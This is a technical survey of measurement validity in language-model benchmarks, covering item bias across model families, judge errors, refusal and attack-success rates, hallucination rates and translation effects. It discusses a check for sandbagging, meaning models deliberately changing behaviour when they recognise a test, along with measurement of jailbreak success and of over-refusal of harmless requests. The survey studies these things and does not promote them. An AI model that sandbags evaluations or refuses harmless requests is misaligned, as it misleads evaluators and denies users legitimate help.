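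Close pairs were much less stable. The table covers pairs from different owners and families whose scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point of each other. The random column gives the median for 1,000 random selections with the same length and mix of subjects and easiness.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items (%) | Reversed on random items (%) | Excess (points) | Excess within families (points) |
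|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 10.5 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1 | 25.2 | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7 | 16.3 | 24.4 | 10.3 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9 | 11.4 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8 | 34.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

At a reversal rate of 50 per cent, the order of two models on the full benchmark would not help predict their order on the low-DIF items. MMLU-Pro comes close to this rate. The problem also extends beyond one-point gaps. Among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, 23.6 per cent reversed on the low-DIF items, compared with 4.5 per cent on randomly chosen items.

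On WinoGrande, the low-DIF items reversed no more pairs than random items did, perhaps partly because the benchmark is short. WinoGrande has 1,267 items and MMLU has 14,042, so a one-point gap is about 13 questions on WinoGrande and 140 on MMLU. Dropping any half of WinoGrande's items already reverses about a third of the near-ties.

The last column of the table changes how to read the others. An item that favours one family should affect any two models from the same family equally, so removing such items should not change their order. Yet near-tied pairs within families also reversed about ten points more often on low-DIF items than on random items, so low-DIF items must differ from the others in some way unrelated to family. Zheng and Yang found that the excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for pairs from different families than for pairs within a family. This difference is roughly 40 to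 60 per cent of the total excess on the four benchmarks. They added this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is less secure than the rest.

Lower precision does not explain the excess. Items selected for low DIF might also separate models poorly, which would make any ranking noisier, so the researchers matched the random selections on discrimination as well. An excess of 14.2 to 24.0 points remained on the four benchmarks. It also remained on all four when they left out any one of the five families.

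The DIF was partly a stable property of the items. When Zheng and Yang split the model owners into two halves and estimated the family effects separately in each, the estimates correlated between .31 and .59. Of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half, 32 to 39 per cent were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Some of this agreement may come from related models that ended up in different halves.

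No family gained from the low-DIF items on every benchmark. Gemma models scored 2.0 points higher on the low-DIF version of MMLU than on the full one, but 0.5 points lower on the low-DIF version of HellaSwag. This result doesn't support correcting all of a family's scores by a fixed amount. If the effects of items that favour different families largely cancel out within a benchmark, that would also help to explain why the overall rankings held.

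Zheng and Yang stress that their selection of low-DIF items does not define a better measure than the full benchmark and is no reason to delete items from it. But their results show that a lead of less than one point between models from different families often depends on which items the benchmark includes.

They also looked for what the high-DIF items had in common. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labelled 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar low-DIF items on ten features, such as whether the question required quantitative reasoning or contained a negation. No feature differed reliably between the two sets. The labels were broad, and nobody checked them against human judgements, so a more specific cause is still possible.

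### A second ability can look like bias

An item may appear to have DIF because it draws on an ability that the matching score leaves out. Suppose a benchmark mostly measures reasoning, but one item also requires knowledge of code, and the log odds of passing it are the sum of a model's reasoning and coding levels. Families A and B have the same average reasoning level, but every model in family A has a coding level of 1 and every model in family B has a coding level of 0. Among models with a reasoning level of 0, those in family A pass 73 per cent of the time and those in family B 50 per cent. The log odds differ by 1 at every level of reasoning, which is the pattern of uniform DIF. The difference disappears once the analyst matches models on both abilities.

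Wallin and Huang put this in general terms. The probability that an analyst observes is an average over models with the same score:

P(pass | score, family) = average of P(pass | all abilities) over that family's models with that score

Even if models with the same abilities are equally likely to answer an item correctly in both families, the families' average success rates on it at a given score will still differ if their models reach that score with different mixes of abilities.

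Whether such an item is biased depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure reasoning alone, the item unfairly favours models that know code. If coding is part of the construct, the score difference reflects a real difference in ability, known as impact, and removing the item would make the benchmark narrower.

School tests offer some evidence that the second case is common. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict an item's DIF from its text, then identified the words that most influenced the predictions. Many of these words belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. However, the text explained only 4 to 32 per cent of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups of pupils they compared, so most of the variation had other causes or was noise.

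To address this explanation, Zheng and Yang matched models on several dimensions of ability instead of one. They allowed up to 256 dimensions and kept the smallest number that predicted held-out answers about as well as the best, which was 8 for WinoGrande and between 16 and 128 for the others. A single missing ability therefore cannot account for their results, but they may not have removed all differences in ability. In five of the ten selections, the largest number of dimensions available predicted best, which suggests that the data contain more structure.

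The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers estimated the abilities. Their main analysis used a fast approximation. When they instead fitted a multidimensional logistic model directly, the excess fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points on BBH and from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU. It was 12.0 points on HellaSwag and 23.1 on MMLU-Pro, and was still well above chance on the same four benchmarks.

A more direct check would swap each low-DIF item for another item that draws on the same abilities to the same degree. Zheng and Yang tried this and found very few suitable replacements. With a strict limit on how much the paired items could differ, the replaceable items carried less than 0.3 per cent of the scoring weight on MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU. With a looser limit, they could replace items carrying 31 per cent of the weight on HellaSwag, and an excess of 6.9 points remained. Without any limit, most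 of the excess remained on all four benchmarks, but on three of them the paired items differed by 26 to 28 percentage points in predicted pass rates. The check therefore can't show how much of the apparent DIF reflects ability.

Adding more dimensions creates the opposite problem. If Qwen models do unusually well on certain items, a flexible enough statistical model will represent this as an ability of Qwen models, even if the real cause is that those questions were in their training data. The DIF estimates will then be too low. An evaluator cannot distinguish a skill from this kind of artefact using the benchmark responses alone, and would have to check whether the advantage carries over to new items that test the same skill.

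### Response habits behind the extra dimensions

Some of the additional dimensions may not be abilities at all. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to the 5,761 items of BBH. Their latent space item response model (LSIRM) places language models and items on a shared two-dimensional map and predicts

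log odds of a correct answer = overall performance + easiness of the item − distance on the map

In an ordinary IRT model with a single ability, a language model with higher ability is more likely to pass each item. The distance term removes this restriction, so two language models with the same overall performance can lie near different items and do well on different parts of the benchmark.

Luo and colleagues found that many items that lay close together shared the same correct answer. On yes/no questions, the ten nearest items from the same task nearly always had the same answer as the item itself, with a score of .96 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

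One BBH task, Web of Lies, shows what this means for individual models. The correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for 128. BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. A model would produce either pattern by giving the same answer to every question, so their close scores of 49 and 51 per cent don't show that they are equally capable. A version of the task with more "Yes" items would put BgGPT well ahead.

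Luo and colleagues did not test for DIF between families. But if the models of one family share such a habit, every item whose correct answer is the favoured one will show DIF in that family's favour. Habits can also differ within a family, which may help explain why near-tied pairs from the same family reversed in Zheng and Yang's data. Two versions of Mistral 7B that differed in their final training answered almost the same number of items correctly on a task about humorous misspellings of names. One was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C.

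The evaluator's scoring method contributes to the pattern. In a separate experiment with up to 18 models and four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and scored the probability of either the option's letter or its full text. Scoring the letter made items with the same correct answer cluster more strongly, by .06 to .09 on the same index. A simple preference for certain letters doesn't fully explain the pattern. When the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the options in the same order, the models chose the same option 57 per cent of the time and the same letter only 19 per cent.

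To see how much these tendencies affect rankings, Luo and colleagues estimated how much better or worse each model did on items with a given correct answer, then removed this effect from the scores. A fine-tuned version of the small model Phi-3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs had total scores only 14 correct answers apart, although there were 2,158 items that only one of them got right. After the adjustment, the Phi model fell from rank 396 to 814 and the Llama model rose from 344 to 97. Across all 1,348 models, the median change was 61 places.

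Models differ in which items they pass even after one allows for their overall performance and answer habits. In a sample of 100 models, the researchers hid about a tenth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. Adding the map to a statistical model that already included overall performance and the effect of each task's correct answers lowered the prediction error (log loss) from .3538 to .3320. The typical probability that the statistical model gave to the actual outcome rose from about 70 to 72 per cent. The gain was small, but it appeared in all ten repetitions.

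Grouping models by developer may be wrong if the relevant difference between them is a habit such as favouring "Yes". Wallin and Huang review methods that infer the groups from the responses instead. In one study they cite, the groups that explained DIF corresponded only weakly to the characteristic a conventional analysis would have used. These methods can also find groups that do not exist. For example, a method that assumes normally distributed abilities may split a pool of old, weak models and new, strong ones into two groups even if every item works the same way in both.

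Removing a suspected habit from the scores does not necessarily improve them. Luo and colleagues tested this by comparing the ranking from letter-based scores with one based on the full text of the options, where the prompt contained no letters. For 17 models, the two rankings correlated at .98. After the researchers estimated and removed the effect of the correct letter, the correlation fell to .88. The text-based ranking is not a perfect standard, but the adjusted scores did not reproduce the results of scoring the text directly.

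## Refusal, attack-success and guessing rates across developers

Safety benchmarks usually rely on a judge instead of the answer key that capability benchmarks usually have, so the judge, as well as the items, can make a score depend on who developed the model. This affects refusal rates, attack success rates and how often models guess when they do not know an answer.

### What a HarmBench refusal rate measures

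HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests, and a model passes an item by refusing. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues tested whether HarmBench scores reflect a single trait. They used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard whose newest models dated from late 2025. Two language models had rated each reply on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the top mark. Sixty-seven per cent of replies passed. Three other HELM datasets also test refusal, but models passed 92 to 94 per cent of their items, which left too little variation to analyse.

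The 398 usable items are 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several IRT models to the rest and measured how well each predicted the hidden ones. The last column shows the log loss converted to the typical probability that the IRT model assigned to the actual outcome.

| IRT model | Log loss | Typical probability |
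|---|---|---|
| One trait, items differ in discrimination | .470 | 63% |
| One trait, all items discriminate equally | .330 | 72% |
| One trait, with a minimum pass rate for each item | .322 | 72% |
| Three traits, one per item type | .258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one per harm topic | .255 | 77% |

The fair test of the single-trait view compares the equal-discrimination model's .322 with the three-trait model's .258, and the three-trait model predicted better in all five random splits of the data. The .470 is unsuitable for this test because the estimation program probably missed the best solution. That IRT model includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case, so it should have fit the training data at least as well, but it fit far worse.

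Copyright explains much of the separation. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends partly on whether it memorised the text, and memorisation has little to do with caution. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at .79, but copyright correlates with them at only .45 and .60. When the researchers dropped the copyright items, using two traits instead of one still improved prediction in every split, but only from .293 to .278. An evaluator who wants a single refusal score could therefore do much better by leaving copyright out.

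Stewart and colleagues then used the Mantel-Haenszel test to look for DIF between developers. They set the threshold so that, if no item had DIF, the chance of flagging any would be 5 per cent.

| Groups | Average pass rates | Items flagged, matched on the single score | Items flagged, matched within item type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (21) and Anthropic (11) | .866 and .889 | 13 | 1 |
| Closed (48) and open-weight (33) | .776 and .507 | 0 | 0 |

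OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have almost the same average, but 13 items work differently for the two groups. Closed and open models differ by 27 percentage points on average, though no items were flagged as working differently between them.

The drop from 13 flags to one is consistent with a second ability looking like bias. This could happen if one developer's models are relatively stricter about copyright and the other's about direct requests. Stewart and colleagues consider this plausible but unproven, because they estimated the ability within each type from the same items they were testing, and such an estimate can absorb a real difference between developers. A second test, based on logistic regression, gave a similar drop from 17 flags to two, but those two did not include the item that the first test still flagged.

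With a looser threshold of 5 per cent for each item separately, 94 items differ between OpenAI and Anthropic under the single score and 50 differ within item types. About 20 would be expected by chance. Either small differences between the developers remain, or the similarity among each developer's models inflates the count.

The lack of flags between closed and open models doesn't prove that the whole gap is impact. If the judges were harsher on the style of open models on every item, the analysis would miss it. Each group also mixes many developers, whose peculiarities may cancel out.

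The researchers acknowledge that the 81 models are a convenience sample, that the developer groups are small and that the judges may be biased. They also analysed only one release of one benchmark, with a strict rule for passing, and did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original judge. The 11 Anthropic entries include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning, so they cover only nine distinct models. Both judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, are among the 81 models, so they graded their own replies. GPT-4o also helped to grade the other OpenAI models, while no Anthropic model was a judge.

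### One structure for every developer

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about dimensions from their eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in the models' abilities but fitted badly (RMSEA = .32). Three factors explained 77 per cent and raised the CFI to .97. They named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they regard two as well established and the third as less certain.

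OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so stricter models tend to score lower on it. Averaging it with two benchmarks that reward refusal therefore cancels part of what they measure, and a strict model can get the same average as a lenient one. When the researchers reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, the ranking from 25 items correlated with the full ranking at .96 instead of .79. The reversed average is a coherent measure of strictness, but a high score no longer means that a model is better.

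The factors also line up with the way the benchmarks score replies:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

This could be a coincidence, since there are only eight benchmarks. But Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, so the judges may account for part of the separation between the factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of loading patterns, which still need validation.

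The paper pools all the models in one analysis. This assumes that every item has the same difficulty and discrimination regardless of who built the model, and that the same three factors describe every developer's models. The paper tests neither assumption, since it contains no DIF analysis by developer and no multi-group factor model. The pool has 36 Qwen models but only six from Anthropic, and only three of those six had complete results on all eight benchmarks. If Anthropic's models followed a different structure, the pooled fit would hardly change.

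Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked that short tests of 25 items predict the full scores of models left out of the calibration. However, they chose those models at random, so the large developers have models in both the calibration and held-out sets. The check therefore gives little evidence of how well the short tests would work for a developer with no models in the calibration. They say in their summary that future models will need a fresh calibration.

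Untested invariance matters most when evaluators use item parameters to judge a model's honesty. The same paper proposes a check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately changes its behaviour because it recognises a test. The check flags models that fail easy items while passing hard ones. At a threshold that flags 10 per cent of 171 ordinary models, it caught 90 per cent of runs in which a prompt told the model to be extra cautious on one category of harm. But a model will show the same pattern if the items that are easy for most developers' models are hard for its own family. Before accusing a model of sandbagging, an auditor should check whether the flags among ordinary models fall mainly on one developer's models.

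### When two attack success rates are comparable

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards produces a reply that the judge labels harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together justify comparing such rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity requires that those estimates be accurate.

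Two rates can fail the coherence condition simply because researchers counted successes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. For the method with the higher rate, the original researchers drew 392 replies to each request and judged the one that looked most harmful. For the other, they judged a single reply. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates measure different things.

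Using the same counting rule for both systems removes this problem, but the choice of rule can still affect which system looks safer. Suppose system A always complies with one request in five and never with the others, while system B has a 20 per cent chance of complying with any request each time it is tried. With one try per request, both have an attack-success rate of 20 per cent. With 50 tries per request, and a single harmful reply counted as a success, A stays at 20 per cent and B rises to almost 100. Both rules are valid, but the first measures the risk from a single attempt and the second measures the risk from someone who keeps trying, so the evaluator has to say which risk "safety" refers to.

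Measurement validity depends on both the requests and the judge. One study reported a success rate above 80 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on supposedly harmful requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten of these requests and found one where complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. A high score on such items may mean only that a model answers permissible questions. Using them could also penalise developers whose policies allow more political content, even if their models follow those policies perfectly.

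The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the success rates were 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64 and 36 per cent with a ChatGPT model as judge. Both Claude models come from Anthropic, so grouping results by developer would not have revealed the problem.

### The judge's errors as an intercept and a loading

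Judge error fits directly into the measurement model from the first section. Let the true rate be the share of replies that really are harmful. The judge's true-positive rate is the probability that it labels a harmful reply as harmful, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it labels a harmless reply as harmful. Labels of "harmful" can come from either kind of reply, so on average

observed rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

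Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true rate

This is a straight line whose intercept is the judge's false-positive rate, the score of a system that never complies. Its loading is the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. A perfect judge has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1, and a judge that labels replies at random has a loading of 0.

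Suppose the judge has a true-positive rate of .95 and a false-positive rate of .02 on system A, but .80 and .10 on system B, whose style is harder for it to read. If both systems have a true rate of .20, the observed rates are .02 + .93 × .20 = .206 for A and .10 + .70 × .20 = .240 for B. The table shows the observed rates at other true rates.

| True rate of both systems | Observed, A | Observed, B | False gap (B minus A) |
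|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .020 | .100 | +.080 |
| .10 | .113 | .170 | +.057 |
| .20 | .206 | .240 | +.034 |
| .50 | .485 | .450 | −.035 |
| .80 | .764 | .660 | −.104 |

When A and B have the same true compliance rate, B looks less safe than A if that rate is below about .35 and safer if it is above. Scalar invariance fails because the intercepts differ, and metric invariance fails because the loadings differ. Comparisons of progress are therefore wrong too. If new safety training halves the true rate of both systems from .20 to .10, the observed rate falls by 45 per cent for A but only 29 per cent for B.

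Testing more requests makes the problem worse, because a larger sample reduces random error but leaves the judge's error unchanged. At a true rate of .20, the false gap of 3.4 points becomes statistically significant with about 1,150 requests to each system. The simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) include judges that favour one group and judges that compress one group's scores. Significance tests on the uncorrected scores produced far too many false positives.

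The intercept may be visible in refusal data. On HarmBench a pass means a refusal, so a judge that wrongly passes some harmful replies gives every model a minimum pass rate. HarmBench was the only one of the eight benchmarks Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed where adding such a minimum improved a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity. They suspect lenient judging is the cause. In Stewart and colleagues' data, adding the minimum improved the fit of the single-trait statistical model but not the three-trait one, so it may partly have made up for the missing traits.

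### Correcting for the judge

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the straight line can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the two systems above, this gives .186/.93 = .20 and .14/.70 = .20. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error rates from a sample of replies that people have also labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) inverts the same formula to turn a limit on the true rate into a limit on the observed rate. A true-rate limit of .10 would become an observed-rate limit of .113 for system A and .170 for system B.

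Human labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to estimate the judge's errors on one model and reuse those estimates for others. Lee and colleagues show that this is sound even if the models differ in accuracy, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is correct, which is measurement invariance for the judge.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to MMLU-Pro exam questions, where the correct answers are known. In biology, the judge's loading was .094 for Gemma and .382 for Qwen, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was the more accurate model by 4.8 percentage points.

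| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human labels for each model, refined with judge scores | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubles the error. When both models use the same error rates, the intercept cancels and the correction divides the observed gap by the loading, so a gap of −12.7 divided by Qwen's loading of .382 becomes about −33. Separate corrections avoid the false certainty, but Gemma's loading is so close to zero that the interval is useless. The last method, which relies mainly on human labels when the judge is poor, got the direction right but overstated the lead.

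In mathematics, the loadings were .397 and .516, close enough that the difference could be chance. The raw scores still put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, even though the two models were practically tied. Failing to detect a difference in the judge's loadings is therefore not enough to justify comparing close scores. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, as Chouldechova and colleagues do for attack success rates.

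These errors concern exam answers, and evidence from safety judging is harder to interpret. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests and 58 per cent of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Because the sample is balanced, the loading is twice the accuracy, minus 1, which gives −.10 for Llama and +.16 for Gemma.

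These loadings do not apply to a whole benchmark, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already called harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The sample also averages about 137 replies for each combination of model and attack type, so a difference of 13 points is only slightly more than chance could produce. The audit does establish that a judge's good record on ordinary replies is little evidence that it will judge difficult ones well, and the difficult ones often determine the score in adversarial testing.

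### Guessing rates on different questions

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator contains only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Because each model failed different questions, each rate is calculated on a different set of questions.

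This can separate models that are equally inclined to guess. Suppose a test has 50 tempting questions and 50 obscure ones. When any model doesn't know the answer, it guesses 80 per cent of the time on the tempting questions and 20 per cent of the time on the obscure ones, and all guesses are wrong.

| What the model knows | Tempting questions failed | Obscure questions failed | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
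|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 40 of the tempting questions | 10 | 50 | 18 | 30% |
| 40 of the obscure questions | 50 | 10 | 42 | 70% |

The three models behave identically on questions they cannot answer, but their rates range from 30 to 70 per cent. The score depends on what a model knows as well as its tendency to guess, so it violates the equation for measurement invariance.

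The published figures allow a rough check of whether this could explain the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon's net score is 54 and Opus's is 48. Combined with the hallucination rates, these imply the following results per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
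|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Opus gave more correct answers than the other model, but also almost four times as many wrong ones. Both models were given the same questions, so these counts fairly describe how often each would mislead a user on this test. They do not yet show that Opus is more likely to guess on a given question.

That requires looking at the questions both models failed. Opus failed about 35 in 100 questions and gave wrong answers to all but about 17 of them. Carbon failed about 41 but gave only about five wrong answers. If the two models failed more than 22 of the same questions, Opus must have given more wrong answers than Carbon on those questions. An overlap that large is plausible, because hard questions tend to be hard for every model, but only the results for individual questions could confirm it.

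The nine-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus supports a much weaker conclusion, because a different mix of failed questions could easily produce it. How many wrong answers a user of Astra would see also depends on the model's accuracy as well as this rate. At a rate of 59 per cent, a model that answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly gets 18 per cent of all questions wrong, and a model that answers half correctly gets 30 per cent wrong.

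Other features of the test limit what its rates show about guessing in general. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, prompted models to answer only if confident and gave them no access to search. A low rate may therefore show that a model follows this instruction well, and the same model might guess more often without it. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

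The original version used one Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade all the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more than the alternatives did, but they do not report its errors by developer. Those errors can affect the hallucination rate because the grader decides whether an imprecise answer is wrong or only partly correct. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many laboratories and kept a set that was hard enough. If a question was kept because particular models failed it, the test will tend to understate what those models know relative to models not used in the filtering. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores and changed the set of failed questions again, so rates from the two versions are not comparable even for the same model.

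## Comparing scores across languages, prompts and task domains

It is easier to test whether scores are comparable across languages or prompt formats than across domains such as coding and biology. Each translated question has an original, and each reformatted prompt contains the same question, so an analyst can check item by item whether the two versions work alike. A coding task has no counterpart in biology, so an analyst who wants to put the two domains on one scale needs models that took both tests, and must assume that the items work the same way for models that took only one.

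### Translated questions

The most direct evidence on translation comes from Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They tested 102 language models on 250 school maths problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and 103 on 400 exam questions in seven languages (Global MMLU). They then fitted separate IRT models for each language and compared the item estimates. All the language models were open-weight and had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

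They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every language puts the items in the same order. Unrelated orders give an average W of one divided by the number of languages, or about .09 for MGSM. W was .544 for difficulty, equivalent to an average correlation of .50 between pairs of languages, but only .185 for discrimination, equivalent to .10. A maths problem that is hard in English therefore tends to be hard in other languages, but one that separates strong from weak models in English may not do so in Japanese.

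Discrimination is difficult to estimate with about 100 models, so noise could explain why the estimates agree so little between languages. To check, Dhar and colleagues split the models at random into two halves and estimated discrimination in each. Within a language, the estimates from the two halves correlated at .61, even though they came from different models. The correlation between languages was only .10 with the same models answering both versions, so noise explains little of the disagreement.

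They then tested the difficulty of individual items for DIF against English. As anchors they used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. Of the remaining items, 48.3 per cent on MGSM and 31.8 per cent on MMLU showed significant DIF. The average shift, ignoring its direction, was 1.14 logits (units of log odds) on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. The effect on a model's chance of passing depends on where it starts:

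| Chance of passing in English | 1 logit harder | 1.14 logits harder | 1.50 logits harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 24% | 18% |
| 80% | 60% | 56% | 47% |
| 95% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

Dhar and colleagues estimate that, for a model with a 50 per cent chance of passing an item, that chance changes by about 22 percentage points on average, and by 38 points on items with significant DIF. The 22-point average is lower than the first row of the table suggests because a few very large shifts raise the average in logits, but no shift can change a 50 per cent chance by more than 50 points.

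These figures probably overstate how much translation changes the questions. The 48.3 per cent figure excludes the anchors, which are the most stable items. If none of the anchors has DIF, about 36 per cent of the whole maths benchmark does. Noise also inflates the average shift, because the average ignores sign and so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. For an item that half of 102 models pass in both languages, noise alone produces an average shift of at least 0.2 logits. For an item that 95 per cent pass, it produces about 0.5. MMLU had larger shifts than MGSM but a smaller share of significant ones, as one would expect if its estimates were noisier.

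Unequal discrimination can also look like a change in difficulty, because the DIF test uses a one-parameter IRT model in which all items discriminate equally. Suppose that when ability falls by one unit, the log odds of passing fall by 1 on the average item but by 2 on one particular item. If models are one unit less able in Swahili, that item will appear to have become one logit harder relative to the average item, even if the translation is perfect. The error grows with the ability gap between languages. It could therefore explain part of the high rate of DIF in Swahili, which was 69 per cent on MMLU, compared with 21 to 27 per cent in the other five languages.

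However, the test could understate the problem because, like other DIF tests, it can't detect a shift that all items share. If translation into Swahili made every question harder, models would look less able in Swahili. Ruling this out would require evidence from people, such as bilingual readers who check whether the translations are clear, or bilingual pupils who take both versions.

Dhar and colleagues describe science and technology questions as the most stable across languages, because the order of difficulty agreed best there. But these questions also had the highest rate of DIF on MMLU, 45.1 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent in the humanities. Both results can be true because, if questions differ widely in difficulty, large shifts in difficulty between languages may leave most of their order intact. Comparing pass rates between languages requires small shifts, which a stable order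 doesn't guarantee.

Rankings of models within a language were more robust. The researchers chose half of the items by their difficulty in one language and used them to rank models in another. For models left out of the item estimates, the typical correlation with the full ranking in the second language was .95 on MGSM and .88 on MMLU. This supports using a shortened test to rank models in Swahili, but not comparing a score of 70 per cent in Swahili with 70 per cent in English.

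Questionnaires add the problem that a model may not answer. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Switching to Chinese tended to raise scores for loyalty, authority and purity (a concern with moral cleanliness) and to lower those for fairness and agreeableness, so no constant correction could align scores across the two languages. These differences aren't differential item functioning (DIF) in the strict sense, because the language may change the trait itself. Separating DIF from a change in the trait would require matching on the trait, and nine models are too few to do that reliably.

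The models gave no usable answer to 17.2 per cent of items in English and 9.5 per cent in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, the figures were 34.1 and 6.5 per cent. Suppose a model would rate four items 5, 4, 3 and 2 in either language, but declines to rate the last one in English. If the scale score is the average of the answered items, it will be 4.0 in English and 3.5 in Chinese because, as with hallucination rates, the two scores cover different questions.

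### Prompt formats as groups

Researchers can run the same item-by-item check on prompt variants. The 2023 paper *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* proposed using DIF methods to do this. It distinguishes prompts that scatter scores at random, which lowers reliability, from prompts that shift scores systematically, which may mean the test has begun to measure a second trait. Averaging over several paraphrases reduces random variation but does not remove a systematic shift they share.

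*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, develops this idea. It treats each prompt configuration, such as a particular order and format of the answer options, as a group. The data contain answers from five open-weight models under 6,005 configurations, far more groups than ordinary DIF methods can handle. The dissertation's method, PrismEval, therefore estimates an effect for each prompt feature and treats the remaining variation in an item's difficulty as random. In simplified form,

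log odds of passing = ability + effect of prompt on model − difficulty − effect of prompt on item

Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks shifted in difficulty in ways that the general effects of the prompt features did not explain, and the dissertation attributes these shifts to ambiguity in the tasks. This suggests that most of the problem lies in the format rather than in individual questions, although with only five models tested, the result may not hold for others.

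Whether a format effect matters depends on the comparison. Suppose two models' log odds of passing a typical item are 1.0 and 0.8, so they pass 73 and 69 per cent of the time. A format that lowers both log odds by 0.5 gives 62 and 57 per cent and keeps the models' order. If it lowers only the first model's log odds, the rates are 62 and 69 per cent and the order reverses. An evaluator can detect the second case by testing both models under several formats. In the first case, the evaluator can't tell from the responses whether the format made the items harder or the models less able.

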